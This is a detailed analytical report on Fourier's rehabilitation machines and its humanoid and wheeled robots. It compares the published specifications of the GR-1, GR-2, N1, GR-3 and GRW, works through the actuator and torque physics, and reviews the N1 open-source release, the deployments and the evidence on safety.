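Force control is the part of this work that carries over most directly to humanoids. A humanoid that reaches past someone in a kitchen needs sensors that detect an unexpected push, joints that yield and a computer that reacts quickly, and Fourier has been building all of these into medical machines for years. Neither trial reported any injuries or other harm from the robots, which is a respectable record for about 2,000 hours of close physical contact, if the patients who finished attended every session.

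The contact in these studies was very gentle, though. The M2's fastest setting was 12.5 centimetres a second. If its moving parts weighed 4 kilograms, they would carry about 0.03 joules of kinetic energy at that speed. If a 71-kilogram GR-3 toppled over and its centre of mass dropped 70 centimetres, it would release nearly 500 joules.

When a patient pushes too hard against the M2, the robot can simply stop because it rests on a solid base. But a two-legged robot that cuts power to its motors falls over, perhaps onto the person the shutdown was meant to protect. Fourier gets little practice with this problem from its exoskeletons, because the M4's frame or the wearer's crutches provide much of the balance.

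Engineers can learn little about grasping or vision from the arm trainers either. On the M2 the patient grips the robot, and on the EMU a therapist fastens the patient's forearm to it. The fruit that patients reach for is on a screen, so the computer already has its exact position. A humanoid has to find a real apple, work out how to hold it and detect if it slips.

Therapists also supervised the treatment in both studies. At Ruijin, they measured each patient's reach and chose the force before a session began. In the EMU trial, they picked the games and adjusted the support. A humanoid helping an older person at home would have to make many of these decisions itself, including when to leave the person alone.

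Engineers who make medical devices get used to listing what could go wrong, testing for it and recording faults. Those habits should help Fourier, which wants to sell the GR-3 for care work, even though approval for an arm trainer would not cover a humanoid.

Fourier's hospital customers may be as valuable to it as its engineering. The company's website lists more than 2,000 institutions in over 40 countries, according to 快科技, but that figure counts a hospital that uses ten machines every day the same as one that bought a single machine years ago. Even a much smaller number would give Fourier places to test new robots and therapists to report problems. Universities can help with testing too. When ETH Zurich, a Swiss technical university, agreed to work with Fourier on the X2 and on arm robots, Professor Riener of ETH said his access to clinics could help get patients to test the company's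 products, according to Fourier Intelligence.

Force control is not rare, so it may not give Fourier an edge over competitors. *Impedance Sliding-Mode Control Based on Stiffness Scheduling for Rehabilitation Robot Systems* describes an arm trainer made by fitting a handle to a standard seven-jointed arm from Rokae, another robot maker, and tested on ten healthy volunteers. The trainer is far from a hospital product, but it suggests that other companies can buy or build much of the same hardware. Fourier's advantage more likely comes from its years of watching patients use its machines. A fair test would measure how hard a GR-3 and a rival's humanoid press when an arm bumps into someone, and record what each robot does next.

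## GR-1, GR-2 and N1: what the published specifications say

Fourier has published detailed specifications for its first three humanoids, the GR-1, GR-2 and N1. The most complete are in its undated online manuals. They give enough information to estimate how long each robot can walk and how hard its knees can push. But nearly all the figures come from Fourier itself, and some changed from one document to the next without explanation.

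| | GR-1 | GR-2 | N1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | July 2023 | September 2024 | April 2025 |
| Height | 1.65 m | 1.75 m | 1.3 m (launch); 1.245 m (manual's table) |
| Weight | 55 kg (2023); 55–60 kg (early 2024); about 52 kg (manual) | 63 kg | 38 kg (launch); about 39 kg (manual's table) |
| Degrees of freedom | 40 (2023); up to 54 (early 2024); up to 44 (manual) | 41 with standard hands; 53 with optional hands | 23 |
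| Hands | Grippers, or hands with 6 degrees of freedom | 6 degrees of freedom each; 12 optional | None |
| Peak joint torque | 300 N·m (2023); 230 N·m (2024 and 2025) | Over 380 N·m (brochure); 436 N·m (manual) | 96 N·m (April 2025); 144 N·m (manual) |
| Torque limit at the knee | Not listed | 366 N·m | 90 N·m |
| Walking speed | 5 km/h | 5 km/h | 2.7 km/h |
| Running speed | Not listed | Not listed | 12.6 km/h (launch); 10.8 km/h (manual's table) |
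| Battery | 460 Wh (early 2024); 483 Wh (manual) | About 950 Wh, detachable | 475 Wh, detachable |
| Time on one charge | About 60 minutes, or 45 walking | About 2 hours | About 2 hours |
| Sensors | Depth camera, motion sensor, microphones | Two-lens camera, motion sensor, microphone; touch sensors in the 12-degree hands | Motion sensor; camera optional |
| Price | Not listed | Not listed | Undecided at launch |

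### GR-1

When Fourier unveiled the GR-1, it said the robot could walk at 5 kilometres an hour and carry up to 50 kilograms, according to JW Insights' *China tech startup Fourier Intelligence launches humanoid robot at Shanghai AI event*. A Fourier specification sheet, probably from February 2024, gives the same speed but a load of only 3 kilograms per hand, which is the more relevant figure for a robot that has to handle objects. Both load figures could be true, since strong legs can support a heavy pack that the arms can't lift. Holding 25 kilograms in each hand at the end of a horizontal 0.6-metre arm would take about 147 newton-metres of torque at each shoulder, twice the shoulder limit Fourier gives for the later GR-2.

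The published peak torque of the strongest joint also fell. The Robot Report's *Fourier Intelligence launches production version of GR-1 humanoid robot* (2023) put the hip's peak torque at 300 newton-metres. The 2024 sheet gives 230 as the maximum for any joint, and so does a brochure from Fourier (2025). Fourier may have changed the actuator or just rated it more cautiously. The lower figure is safer to use because the company has kept to it since.

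Fourier's *About GR-1*, the robot's manual, lists three actuators in the neck, three in the waist, seven in each arm and six in each leg, for a total of 32 joints. Two hands with six motors each bring the total to 44. The manual also gives a total of 34, which fits a version with a simple gripper on each arm. In a brochure from about the same time as the 2024 sheet, Fourier claims 54. That would take 11 movements per hand, so the company may have counted finger joints that bend together as separate joints, in which case 44 is the better count.

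In each hand, the thumb can swing across the palm and rotate, while the four fingers can only curl. The robot can wrap its fingers around a bottle, but it cannot spread them or bend a fingertip while keeping the rest of the finger straight, as people do when they pick up a coin.

The battery was the GR-1's most obvious weakness. It lasted about 45 minutes when the robot was walking and took 315 minutes to charge, about seven times as long. The charging time appears to have been calculated rather than measured, since dividing the battery's 483 watt-hours by the charger's 92 watts (46 volts at 2 amps) gives exactly 315 minutes. Lithium batteries usually charge more slowly as they fill up, which this calculation doesn't account for.

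The GR-1 has a depth camera, which measures how far away things are, and a motion sensor that detects tilt and acceleration. Fourier's product page lists one camera, but the manual describes two. The robot's main computer is a small desktop PC with an Intel i7 processor.

### GR-2

The GR-2 is 10 centimetres taller and 8 kilograms heavier than the GR-1. Fourier announced it on 30 September 2024 with 53 degrees of freedom and a load of 3 kilograms per arm, the same load as the GR-1, according to RoboticsTomorrow's *Fourier Unveils the Next-Generation Humanoid Robot GR-2* (2024) and The Robot Report.

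Fourier's *About GR-2* shows that the GR-2 has 53 degrees of freedom only with optional hands, which have 12 each. The standard hands have six each, as on the GR-1, for a total of 41. The rest of the body has three fewer joints than the GR-1's. The neck went from three degrees of freedom to two and the waist from three to one, so the GR-2 can turn its torso but has to lean from the hips. Fourier did not explain the change. Fewer joints make a robot lighter, cheaper and easier to control, and many tasks at a table do not need a flexible waist.

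The optional hands are the larger advance. Fourier equips them with six arrays of touch sensors, which it says can measure force, recognise an object's shape and material, and help the robot adjust its grip. Touch is useful here because the hand often blocks the camera's view of where the fingers meet the object. Fourier has not said how often the hand recognises a material correctly.

The battery holds twice as much energy as the GR-1's, lasts about two hours and charges in about two. It is removable, so an operator with a spare can keep the robot running. It weighs up to 9 kilograms, about a seventh of the robot's weight. Fourier rates it for at least 500 cycles that each use 80% of the charge. Each cycle would last about 1.6 hours, so a robot working eight hours a day would go through 500 in 100 days. The battery would still work after that, but it would probably hold noticeably less charge.

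The GR-2's brochure and manual give three different torque figures. The brochure, which Fourier was still offering in September 2026, gives peak torques of more than 380 newton-metres. The manual gives 436 in its summary and 366 for the hip and knee in its table of joint limits. The 366 figure is the most useful because it is listed with a speed for the same joint, and engineers put limits of this kind into control software.

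The GR-2 has a second, smaller computer for perception, which can do 6 trillion simple operations a second. That is fast enough to recognise objects in camera images but far too slow to run the large trained models that now control many robots. Those models would have to run on another machine, or on a much faster onboard computer like the one in Max.

### N1

Fourier built its earlier humanoids for industrial clients, while the N1 is for "grassroots innovators", as research director Cai Yusheng told Qiao (2025), in *Chinese Robotics Pioneer Fourier Unveils First Open-Source Android*. The N1 is about as tall as an eight-year-old and has 12 joints in its legs, 10 in its arms and one in its waist. It has no hands, its head does not move, and the camera is optional.

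These omissions make the N1 a robot for studying movement. It can't pick up a bottle unless its owner adds a hand and a camera. According to its manual, Fourier found that it could climb slopes of 15 to 20 degrees and steps 20 centimetres high, stand on one leg, and walk on stairs without a camera. To walk on stairs it can't see, a robot has to detect each step from the angles of its joints and the tilt of its body, and correct its balance after its foot has landed.

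The manual's introduction gives a running speed of 3.5 metres a second, or 12.6 kilometres an hour, but the table gives 10.8 kilometres an hour. The two also give slightly different heights and weights. The table lists the main processor with 8 cores, though the GR-1's manual correctly lists the same Intel chip with 14. These errors are minor, but they suggest that nobody checked the manual closely, which is a reason not to rely too much on any one number in it.

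The N1's stated battery life of two hours is believable only for gentle use. The battery stores 475 watt-hours and the robot's rated power is about 460 watts, so at that power it would last about an hour. To last two hours, the robot would have to average about half its rated power, which probably rules out much running.

### Inside Fourier's actuators

All three robots use the *Fourier Smart Actuator*, or FSA, which Fourier introduced with the GR-1. Like the joint units in Fourier's exoskeletons, it has a single housing that contains a motor, a reducer (the gears), an encoder that measures the joint's angle, and a driver. The driver's electronics turn commands from the main computer into current in the motor's coils, and more current gives more torque.

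Combining the parts into one unit saves space and wiring. In the GR-1, power and network cables connect the actuators in a chain, but a break can affect everything further along. The three waist actuators share a chain with the right leg, so a bad connector at the waist might disable the leg as well. According to The Robot Report, Fourier makes its own actuators, as it does its exoskeleton parts, partly to control their cost.

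The gear ratio is the hardest choice. It is the number of times the motor turns for each turn of the joint. At 8:1, the joint gets about eight times the motor's torque at an eighth of its speed. A higher ratio lets a small motor produce more torque at the joint, but makes the joint slower and much harder to push back by hand.

Two actuators from another manufacturer, CubeMars, show how large the effect is because they have motors of similar size but very different gears. The ratios, peak torques and push-back torques below come from OpenELAB's *CubeMars AK80-8 Actuator BLDC Motor Compact High-Torque Power* and *CubeMars AK80-64 Actuator BLDC Motor Compact High-Torque Power*, and the other rows follow from the motor data on the same pages.

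| | 8:1 gears | 64:1 gears |
|---|---|---|
| Peak torque | 25 N·m | 120 N·m |
| Top speed without a load, at 48 volts | 360 turns a minute | 60 turns a minute |
| Heat in the motor while holding 20 N·m | About 69 watts | About 1 watt |
| Torque needed to push the joint back | 0.75 N·m | 4.7 N·m |
| Extra mass felt at the end of a 30 cm arm | About 40 grams | About 2.6 kilograms |

The last row matters most for safety. When someone pushes a robot's arm, the arm has to spin the motor backwards through the gears. With 64:1 gears, the motor's rotor must turn 64 times as fast as the joint, and the resistance to a sudden push grows with the square of the ratio:

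inertia felt at the joint = inertia of the rotor × ratio²

Raising the ratio from 8:1 to 64:1 therefore multiplies it by about 64. A light rotor inside the shoulder then acts like a 2.6-kilogram weight in the robot's hand, which adds to the impact if the arm swings into someone's face. Force-control software can make the joint yield, but it takes time to react, so the first few milliseconds of a collision depend almost entirely on the hardware.

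Falls are similar, except that the robot suffers the damage. Suppose the arm hits the floor and the impact forces the joint from rest to 5 radians a second (a bit less than one turn a second) in a hundredth of a second. With 64:1 gears, the teeth have to transmit about 116 newton-metres just to get the rotor moving, which is nearly the actuator's peak torque. With 8:1 gears, they have to transmit only about 2 newton-metres, so the joint gives way and the teeth survive.

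Low gear ratios make the motor run hotter, because it has to work much harder to hold a steady load. Designers of small four-legged robots usually accept this. jeffliulab's *Actuators and Drives* gives a ratio of 6:1 for MIT's Mini Cheetah and about 9:1 for Unitree's A1, but lists the ratio of Fourier's actuators only as "selectable".

The type of gearbox also matters. The first FSA units used a *harmonic reducer*, in which an oval plug turns inside a thin, flexible steel cup and presses the cup's teeth against a rigid outer ring. If the cup has 100 teeth and the ring 102, a full turn of the plug moves the cup by two teeth, for a ratio of 50:1. Harmonic reducers are compact and have almost no play, which makes them popular in robot arms, but a shock can damage the cup. A *planetary gearbox* has a central gear that drives several others around the inside of a toothed ring. With 12 teeth on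 the central gear and 84 on the ring, the ratio is 8:1. Planetary gearboxes have more play than harmonic reducers but withstand shocks better.

Fourier doesn't list the gearbox type or ratio in the GR-2 and N1 manuals. The GR-2's knee can turn at up to 6.5 radians a second, or about 62 turns a minute, while the N1's can reach 155 turns a minute. The N1's higher speed probably comes from a lower gear ratio, which would suit a robot that laboratories expect to fall over, though a different motor could also explain it.

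The joint tables show how Fourier reuses parts. The GR-2 has seven different combinations of torque and speed, matching the seven actuator types Fourier advertises. Two of the N1's three combinations, about 54 newton-metres at 14.7 radians a second and about 30 at 16.8, are almost identical to the GR-2's. The N1 also uses the newer FSA 2.0 series, according to CNMRA, so the two robots very likely share these actuators. That would reduce costs and make spare parts easier to stock.

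From the GR-2 on, each actuator has two encoders. Designers normally put one on the motor and the other after the gears, so that the computer can detect any twist or play between them. Fourier says this doubles the accuracy of control. The GR-2's leg encoders are 23-bit, so they divide a full turn into about 8.4 million steps. The coarser of the N1's two encoders has 16,384 steps, and even one of those steps is less than a quarter of a millimetre at the end of a 0.6-metre arm. Bending in the arm and camera errors are usually larger, so the GR-2's extra resolution probably helps more with measuring speed smoothly than with reaching the right position.

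Neither manual lists a force sensor at the wrist or ankle. A robot can estimate force from the current in its motors, but friction in the gears makes light contact hard to detect. With the 64:1 actuator, a push of less than about 16 newtons at the end of a 30-centimetre arm might not move the joint. Fourier later developed a six-axis force sensor, which measures pushes in three directions and twists around three axes. *Fourier’s New Six-Axis Robot Sensor to Cost Just Half as Much* (Qiao, 2025) cites an insider who said it would cost less than 5,000 yuan, about half the usual price. For a humanoid with four of them, one at each wrist and ankle, the saving would be around 20,000 yuan.

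### How much torque a knee needs

Imagine a GR-1 standing on one bent leg. The knee has to support everything above it, including the other leg, or about 45 of the robot's 55 kilograms. If that weight acts 0.2 metres from the joint, measured horizontally, the knee needs

45 × 9.81 × 0.2 ≈ 88 newton-metres

just to stand still. With a thigh as long as the GR-2's, this is a moderate crouch with the thigh about 32 degrees from vertical. A deeper crouch increases the distance and the torque, while a straight leg needs almost none, because the weight then passes through the joint.

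The GR-1's published peak torque is 230 newton-metres, so if its knee is as strong as its strongest joint, standing like this uses 38% of the peak. A motor can hold its peak only briefly, because the heat in its coils grows with the square of the torque. The torque it can sustain is called the *continuous* or *rated* torque, and Fourier does not list one for the knees of any of the three robots. The 64:1 CubeMars actuator has a peak of 120 newton-metres and a rated torque of 48, or 40% of its peak. At the same ratio, the GR-1's knee could sustain 92 newton-metres, only slightly more than the crouch requires. Fourier's actuators may have better or worse cooling than the CubeMars one.

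Landing takes more torque because the leg has to stop the body as well as hold it up. If the robot drops from a height *h* and its knee brings it to rest over a distance *d*, the average force on the leg is

weight × (1 + *h* ÷ *d*)

If the robot drops from a 20-centimetre step and stops over 10 centimetres, the landing force is three times its weight. The knee then needs about 265 newton-metres of torque, more than the GR-1's peak. Stopping over 20 centimetres would reduce that to 177, which is why people bend their knees when they jump down from something.

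Absorbing a landing also takes speed as well as strength. After a 20-centimetre drop, the body is moving at about 2 metres a second. With the weight 0.2 metres from the knee, the joint has to fold at about 10 radians a second. The GR-2's knee has plenty of torque, at 366 newton-metres, but its speed limit is 6.5 radians a second, so in this posture it could keep up with a drop of only about 9 centimetres. In a higher drop, the leg couldn't fold fast enough and would pass more of the shock on to the gears and frame.

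The N1 has the opposite problem, because its knee is easily fast enough but not strong enough. A robot of its size needs about 47 newton-metres in the same crouch, about half of the 90 that the N1's knee can produce, but a 20-centimetre drop onto one leg would take about 142. The knee could manage that only if the 144 newton-metres given in the manual's summary is the true peak.

These calculations are for a drop onto one leg. A robot walking down a stair lowers itself with the back leg first, so the front foot may fall only a few centimetres, and landing on both feet halves the load on each knee. Fourier's statement that the N1 can handle 20-centimetre stairs is therefore quite plausible. The calculations also help explain why the N1 is the model that runs, since it is light and its joints can move quickly enough to absorb each step.

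### What Fourier opened with the N1

On 11 April 2025 Fourier released the N1's parts list, structural drawings, assembly guide and basic operating software. Qiao also lists "core control systems" in the package. Cai told Qiao that Fourier would gradually open important modules for whole-body movement and for coordinating several tasks after the launch. The designs of the actuators and the GR robots remain proprietary, according to Sacra's *Fourier's asymmetric open-source strategy*. Gu Jie therefore exaggerated in describing the release as "open-sourcing everything" (zhangxinyue, 2025, *China Unveils First Open-Source Humanoid Robot Fourier N1*).

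In late 2024, the Fourier Intelligence GitHub page already offered digital models of the company's larger robots, the GR series, and code for teaching them to walk. A laboratory could first train a walking policy by trial and error in Isaac Gym, Nvidia's simulator, where thousands of virtual robots can fall without damaging hardware. It would then test the policy in a second simulator, such as MuJoCo, because a policy that works in only one probably relies on errors in that simulator's physics. Finally, it would load the policy onto the real robot with Fourier's deployment code.

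The N1 release added the robot's drawings and parts list. With these, a university workshop could cut the aluminium frame, print or order the plastic parts, and replace a broken shin without waiting for a delivery from Shanghai. It could also lengthen a leg, move the battery or design a mount for a hand. On a robot whose designs are unpublished, this work usually means measuring parts by hand and risking the warranty.

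The actuators are the main obstacle to building an N1 from scratch. The robot needs 23: four that produce 90 newton-metres of torque, seven that produce 54 and twelve that produce 30. Fourier is the simplest source. A laboratory could use another company's actuators, but it would have to redesign the mounts, connect different electronics, correct the digital model and then retrain the walking policy, since a policy trained for one set of motors often fails on another. Fourier says the joint limits in the N1's manual come from the same digital model, so researchers' simulations start with the company's own figures.

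The claim, repeated by zhangxinyue, that developers can copy the N1 at almost no cost is true only of the design files. Fourier had not set a price for the robot at launch. Cai said that some buyers wanted kits to assemble and others wanted a finished robot to develop further. Sacra puts Unitree's cheapest humanoids for developers at roughly $13,500 to $16,000 and argues that Fourier would find it hard to compete on hardware alone. It sees the N1 as a way to attract laboratories that may later buy a GR-2 or GR-3. This seems right, since a laboratory that has written its software for the N1 has a good reason to stay with the same actuators and tools, and it fits with what Fourier kept closed.

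Being able to download a drawing does not automatically give anyone the right to manufacture the part or sell a modified robot. Some open licences allow both, while others forbid commercial use or require people to publish their changes. Neither Qiao nor zhangxinyue named the N1's licence when they covered the launch, and Fourier's GitHub page listed licences separately for each set of files. The licence may not matter much to a research group, but a startup would need to check the terms for both the drawings and the code before building a product on them.

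### How well the robots hold up

The main evidence for the N1's durability is Fourier's statement that it completed more than 1,000 hours of outdoor trials, which included recovering from falls. The figure is hard to interpret because the company did not report how many robots it used, how often they fell or what broke. The total would be impressive for one robot, but it would provide much less evidence about wear if ten robots ran for 100 hours each.

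Videos have the same limitation. In 2025 Fourier showed the N1 turning cartwheels, which Popular Science's *This humanoid robot can cartwheel surprisingly well* described as a sign of robust hardware. A cartwheel puts a lot of stress on the arms and shoulders, so a robot that completes one has strong joints and a good control program. But viewers see only the successful attempts, so the video could look the same if the N1 managed just one cartwheel in twenty.

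Fourier did not take part in the half-marathon for humanoid robots in Beijing on 19 April 2025, eight days after the N1's release. Cai told zhangxinyue that the company was concentrating on new technology and real applications. That is a reasonable choice for a small team, and a race is a poor measure of usefulness. But the 21-kilometre race would have tested the N1's batteries, joints and balance in public, and without it the robot had no result that anyone could compare with those of other robots.

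There seems to be no independent teardown of any of the three robots to identify the gears and bearings and check for wear. Outside reviews are little help. The GR-1 review by Robozaps, a robot reseller, is mostly a list of specifications, and it marks the battery life and load as undisclosed even though Fourier has published both. University experiments with the GR-1 are better evidence that it works, but researchers rarely report how often they had to repair it.

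Fourier must know much more than the published specifications include. It had delivered over 100 GR-1s by April 2025, according to zhangxinyue, and a company that repairs its customers' robots learns which joints fail and after how many hours. A buyer would learn more from the average time between failures for the GR-1's knee than from another figure for its peak torque.

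## GR-3, GR Nano and GRW: robots for care and workplaces, and the record of their use

Fourier launched the GR-3, its first full-size "Care-bot", on 6 August 2025. Fourier's launch announcement, *Meet GR-3* (2025), presents the robot as a companion that can help visitors in public places, comfort children and respond to older people. The company planned to add health monitoring, physical rehabilitation and help with moving about later. TechNode's *Fourier Intelligence unveils the Care-bot GR-3, its first full-sized companion humanoid robot* (2025) listed health monitoring and rehabilitation among the robot's services without mentioning that they were planned for later.

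The GR-3 is 165 centimetres tall and has two small screens for eyes. Its foam padding is covered in Alcantara, a suede-like material common in car interiors. Fourier's brochure *A Caring and Capable Companion* (2025) calls the structure lighter and more compact than before, but at 71 kilograms the GR-3 weighs 8 kilograms more than the GR-2, which is 10 centimetres taller. The padding and two extra waist joints may account for some of the extra weight.

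As with the GR-2, the advertised number of degrees of freedom depends on the hands. Fourier's manual, *About GR-3*, lists 31 joints in the head, waist, arms and legs. The standard hands add six each, for a total of 43, and the optional hands add 12 each, for a total of 55. Each arm can carry about 3 kilograms, the same as the GR-2's.

The two batteries hold 936 watt-hours, slightly less than the GR-2's single battery, but Fourier gives a running time of three hours, compared with two for the GR-2. To last that long, the robot would have to average about 312 watts, a third of its rated power, so the figure probably assumes a lot of standing and talking. At that rate the smaller battery alone would last 45 minutes, long enough for someone to replace the larger one.

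Fourier also sells the GR-3C, a version with a hard shell of aluminium and plastic and a ring-shaped display for a face. In its brochure, Fourier proposes the GR-3C for rehabilitation training and high-risk work and the padded GR-3 for companionship, so it expects the hard-shelled model to do more of the physical work with patients.

### How the GR-3 responds to a voice or a touch

Suppose an older man standing to one side of the robot calls it. His voice reaches the nearest of its four microphones first, and the computer works out his direction from the delay:

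delay = distance between microphones × sin(angle) ÷ speed of sound

If two microphones are 10 centimetres apart and a person speaks from 30 degrees to one side, the sound reaches one microphone about 0.15 milliseconds before the other. The robot then turns towards the person. Its head can turn 80 degrees each way and its waist 150, so it can face someone directly behind it without taking a step. The camera finds and follows the person's face, and the eyes on the screens move to match.

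This first reaction comes from fixed rules, which Fourier calls "fast thinking". If the man then says he slept badly, a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, composes the reply. *Fourier Launches First Humanoid Care Robot, Advancing Emotional AI in Robotics* (zhangxinyue, 2025) reports that repeated or subtle interactions also go to the large model. The division makes sense because people expect a head to turn at once but will wait a moment for an answer.

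The robot has 31 pressure sensors, and a pat can make it blink, move its eyes or form a heart with its hands. The brochure lists touch sensing on the head, torso and 12-joint hands, but not on the arms or legs. The sensors can detect a pat on the head, but the robot would have to rely on its motors to detect that its forearm is pressing against someone's ribs, because the sensors are little help there.

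The standard computer has an ordinary eight-core AMD processor, which would struggle to run a large language model quickly. Conversation therefore probably depends on a network connection, unless the buyer pays for a more powerful option such as Nvidia's Jetson Thor, the computer in Max. If it does, a hospital would want to know where recordings of its patients go.

An operator can also control the robot remotely while wearing a headset, such as Meta's Quest or Apple's Vision Pro. The robot copies the operator's movements, which could let a nurse or technician help with a difficult task from another room.

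### GR Nano and GRW

The GR Nano is a desktop companion robot that reacts to touch and develops a "personality" as its owner uses it, according to 金融界's *直击WAIC2026｜傅利叶“猫猫头”机器人家族等多款新品亮相* (2026). Despite its name, it is not a small walking humanoid. Fourier showed it at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2026 as part of a "cat-head" family with the GR-3 and the GR Mini, which is for guiding visitors, performing and keeping older people company in public places. A desktop robot can't fetch things, but it avoids the risk of falling on someone and most of the cost of legs and hands.

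Fourier launched the GRW, its first wheeled robot with two arms, at the same conference. It weighs about 160 kilograms and has 29 degrees of freedom, not counting its hands, according to *Wheeled Dual-arm Robot Adapts to Diverse Tasks* (Du and Li, 2026). Its height adjusts from 1.16 to 1.65 metres, and it can reach from the floor to a height of two metres. It runs for up to four hours on a charge, and users can change its battery without switching the robot off.

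Fourier advertises the GRW's shoulder width of 585 millimetres for narrow aisles, but the whole machine is 618 millimetres wide, which is the width that matters for doorways. DoNews' *傅利叶发布首款轮式双臂机器人GRW* (2026), an automatically generated news item, gives a working radius of two metres. Du and Li put the horizontal radius at 895 millimetres, which is consistent with the 1.97-metre span they give for both arms.

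The GRW can carry 16 kilograms, although Du and Li don't say whether that is with one arm or both. They list "transfer assistance" among its tasks, which in care usually means helping someone move from a bed to a chair. Sixteen kilograms is about a quarter of a 60-kilogram person's weight, so the GRW might steady a patient who can partly stand, or take some of the load from a nurse, but it could not safely lift a patient by itself.

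### What wheels gain and lose

Wheels make it much easier to carry a load. If the GRW holds 16 kilograms at its full 895 millimetres, the combined centre of mass moves forward by

16 × 0.895 ÷ 176 ≈ 0.08 metres

The machine's front is about 36 centimetres from its middle, so it has a large margin before it tips. Holding 3 kilograms in each hand, 0.6 metres in front of its body, moves a GR-3's centre of mass forward by about 5 centimetres. This shift matters much more for a robot whose feet may extend only about 15 centimetres in front of its ankles, and it has to lean back to compensate.

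A wheeled robot also needs no power to stand. Its designers can put a heavy battery low in the base, which improves its balance and running time. If the motors lose power, the GRW stays upright and brakes lock its joints, according to DoNews. The brakes keep an arm from dropping onto a patient, but someone caught between a locked arm and a bed rail can't push the arm away.

The GRW can't climb stairs, and raised thresholds, loose rugs and cables may stop it. This hardly matters in a hospital with lifts and flat floors, but it could be a daily problem in an older person's flat. The robot's weight is also a hazard. At a slow walking pace of one metre a second, a 160-kilogram machine has 80 joules of kinetic energy, enough to hurt someone badly against a wall. The GRW therefore depends heavily on its navigation system, which Du and Li report can avoid moving obstacles on all sides.

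### A change of market

Fourier presented the GR-1 and GR-2 as general-purpose robots, but its newer machines are more specialized. The GR-3 moves around and talks but lifts very little, the GRW lifts but can't use stairs, and the GR Nano stays on a table. This suggests that Fourier no longer expects one body to suit every buyer, at least for now.

In early 2026 Gu Jie set out a plan he called "1+3+X", under which Fourier would run the care business itself and share work in guiding, industry and research with partners. This is a sensible division for a company of its size. Fourier already knows hospitals, but a factory robot needs someone who understands the production line and will repair it at any hour. *Fourier Showcases 'Tech + Ecosystem' at WRC 2026* (Li, 2026) describes a similar approach, in which Fourier offers outside developers access to its hardware, suppliers and test sites through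 investments and joint research.

The GRW only partly fits the plan. A week before the launch, 快科技 described it as a robot specifically for elder care and rehabilitation. By the launch, its uses also included warehouses and factories. The wider list is reasonable because lifting boxes and supporting a patient both need strong arms, but it may also mean Fourier doubts it can sell enough of them for care alone.

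### Where the humanoids have been used

Fourier's best-documented sale for care use is in Malaysia, where PERKESO, the country's social security organisation, opened a rehabilitation centre with the company's equipment in June 2026. The deal was worth on the order of ten million yuan. Most of the patients are young workers with spinal or brain injuries from accidents, according to 第一财经.

Chinese outlets disagree on whether the centre already has humanoids. 第一财经 reported that the centre had brought in GR-series robots. A day or two later, 界面新闻's *傅利叶“智能康复港”应用解决方案落地马来西亚* (2026) reported that the centre would bring them in under a separate strategic agreement. 每日经济新闻's *傅利叶拿下马来西亚国家级康复项目* (2026) describes this part of the project as "clinical validation" of humanoids. The last two accounts are most consistent with a humanoid pilot attached to an order for rehabilitation machines. 界面新闻's figure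 of more than 1,000 patients treated refers to treatment with those machines.

每日经济新闻 also printed a photograph, supplied by Fourier, of a GR-3 guiding patients through exercises. The caption gives no hospital or date. A robot that demonstrates an arm movement for a group to copy would be useful if it kept patients exercising, but it would not be helping them physically.

Fourier's longest-running example in China has the same limitation, since the machines described are all medical. The Gaohang community rehabilitation centre in Shanghai has used Fourier's RehabHub since 2022 and has treated more than 4,600 people, according to Securities Times. The Shanghai government's *Intelligent robots aid elderly rehabilitation in Shanghai* (2026) describes a stroke patient there who trained on an exoskeleton, an arm robot and a digital system for hand-eye coordination. *傅利叶:用真实场景,定义有温度的具身智能康养* (2026),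 a promotional profile in the newsletter datayuan, also describes medical equipment at Yangzhi, a larger rehabilitation hospital in Shanghai.

Fourier's humanoids appear mostly at exhibitions. In January 2026, at the CES technology show in Las Vegas, visitors could talk to a GR-3, touch it and watch it dance, according to Fourier (2026). In Shanghai that July, Fourier built a model home where GR-3s received guests, delivered items and kept watch. A visitor could say "I'm thirsty", and the robot was supposed to interpret the request, find the right place, plan a route and bring something. In August, Fourier staged "A Robot Butler's Day" at the World Robot Conference, where several GR-3s divided up similar jobs when visitors gave spoken commands.

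The thirsty-visitor demonstration is more impressive than a dance because the robot has to connect a vague remark to an object and a place. But the company had chosen the furniture and could map the rooms in advance, while in a real home people move things like cups. Li and 金融界 both describe the robots as acting autonomously, but neither reports a success rate or whether staff could take over.

| Place and date | Robots | Task | Control | Stage | Reported by |
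|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CES, Las Vegas, January 2026 | GR-3 | Conversation, touch games, dancing | Not stated | Exhibition | Fourier |
| World AI Conference, Shanghai, July 2026 | GR-3s, number not given | Receiving guests, deliveries, home security | Described as autonomous | Exhibition | 金融界 |
| World Robot Conference, August 2026 | Several GR-3s | The same, plus companionship | Spoken commands, then described as autonomous | Exhibition | Li |
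| PERKESO centre, Malaysia, June 2026 | GR series, number not given | Clinical validation in rehabilitation | Not stated | Signed agreement; pilot | 界面新闻 and 每日经济新闻 |
| Gaohang centre, Shanghai, since 2022 | Exoskeletons and arm trainers | Walking and arm exercises | Machines working with therapists | Continuing work | Securities Times |

There is less evidence from other workplaces. WIPO reports that Fourier is expanding into manufacturing, logistics, education and commercial services, but names no factory, bank, showroom or school where one of the company's humanoids works regularly. The datayuan profile puts deliveries of the GR-2 at more than 100 but doesn't name the buyers. Universities have used Fourier's humanoids for experiments, which can be worth publishing even if the robot fails half the time. The record so far supports the claim that Fourier can sell and demonstrate humanoids,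 but it doesn't include a site where one has done the same useful work for months, with a count of how often staff had to step in.

### How patients and older people have responded

The reports on PERKESO contain no results from the humanoid trial, and the accounts of the exhibitions describe what visitors could do but not how older people reacted. Visitors' enjoyment of a five-minute meeting with a robot is also poor evidence of how a care home resident would feel about it after three months.

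The lack of evidence extends beyond Fourier. Piau (2026), in *China’s Humanoid-Robotics Strategy and Health Care Applications*, draws on visits to 18 sites in Shanghai, Hangzhou and Beijing in June 2026. Piau found the hardware remarkably mature, but its uses in health care mostly ill-defined and evidence-based methods for introducing the robots largely absent. Piau sees only limited, transitional value in the human shape for care. Piau also argues that China's robot makers will need the expertise of European and North American institutions. The article is therefore partly an argument for those institutions' importance, but that doesn't make the observation about missing evidence less credible.

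A good study of the GR-3 would compare it with a tablet that uses the same language model and voice. If residents were equally happy talking to the tablet, the robot's legs, padding and 71-kilogram weight would add cost and risk with very little benefit. The study would also have to last long enough for the novelty to wear off, and record falls, unwanted contact and the staff time spent on charging, cleaning and supervising the robot.

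### Safety standards and certificates

Fourier's products hold 12 international certifications, including clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration and approval under the European Union's medical device rules, according to 界面新闻. Such approvals cover a specific device for a specific purpose. Gu told 第一财经 that each rehabilitation robot in the PERKESO project also needed local registration before clinical use.

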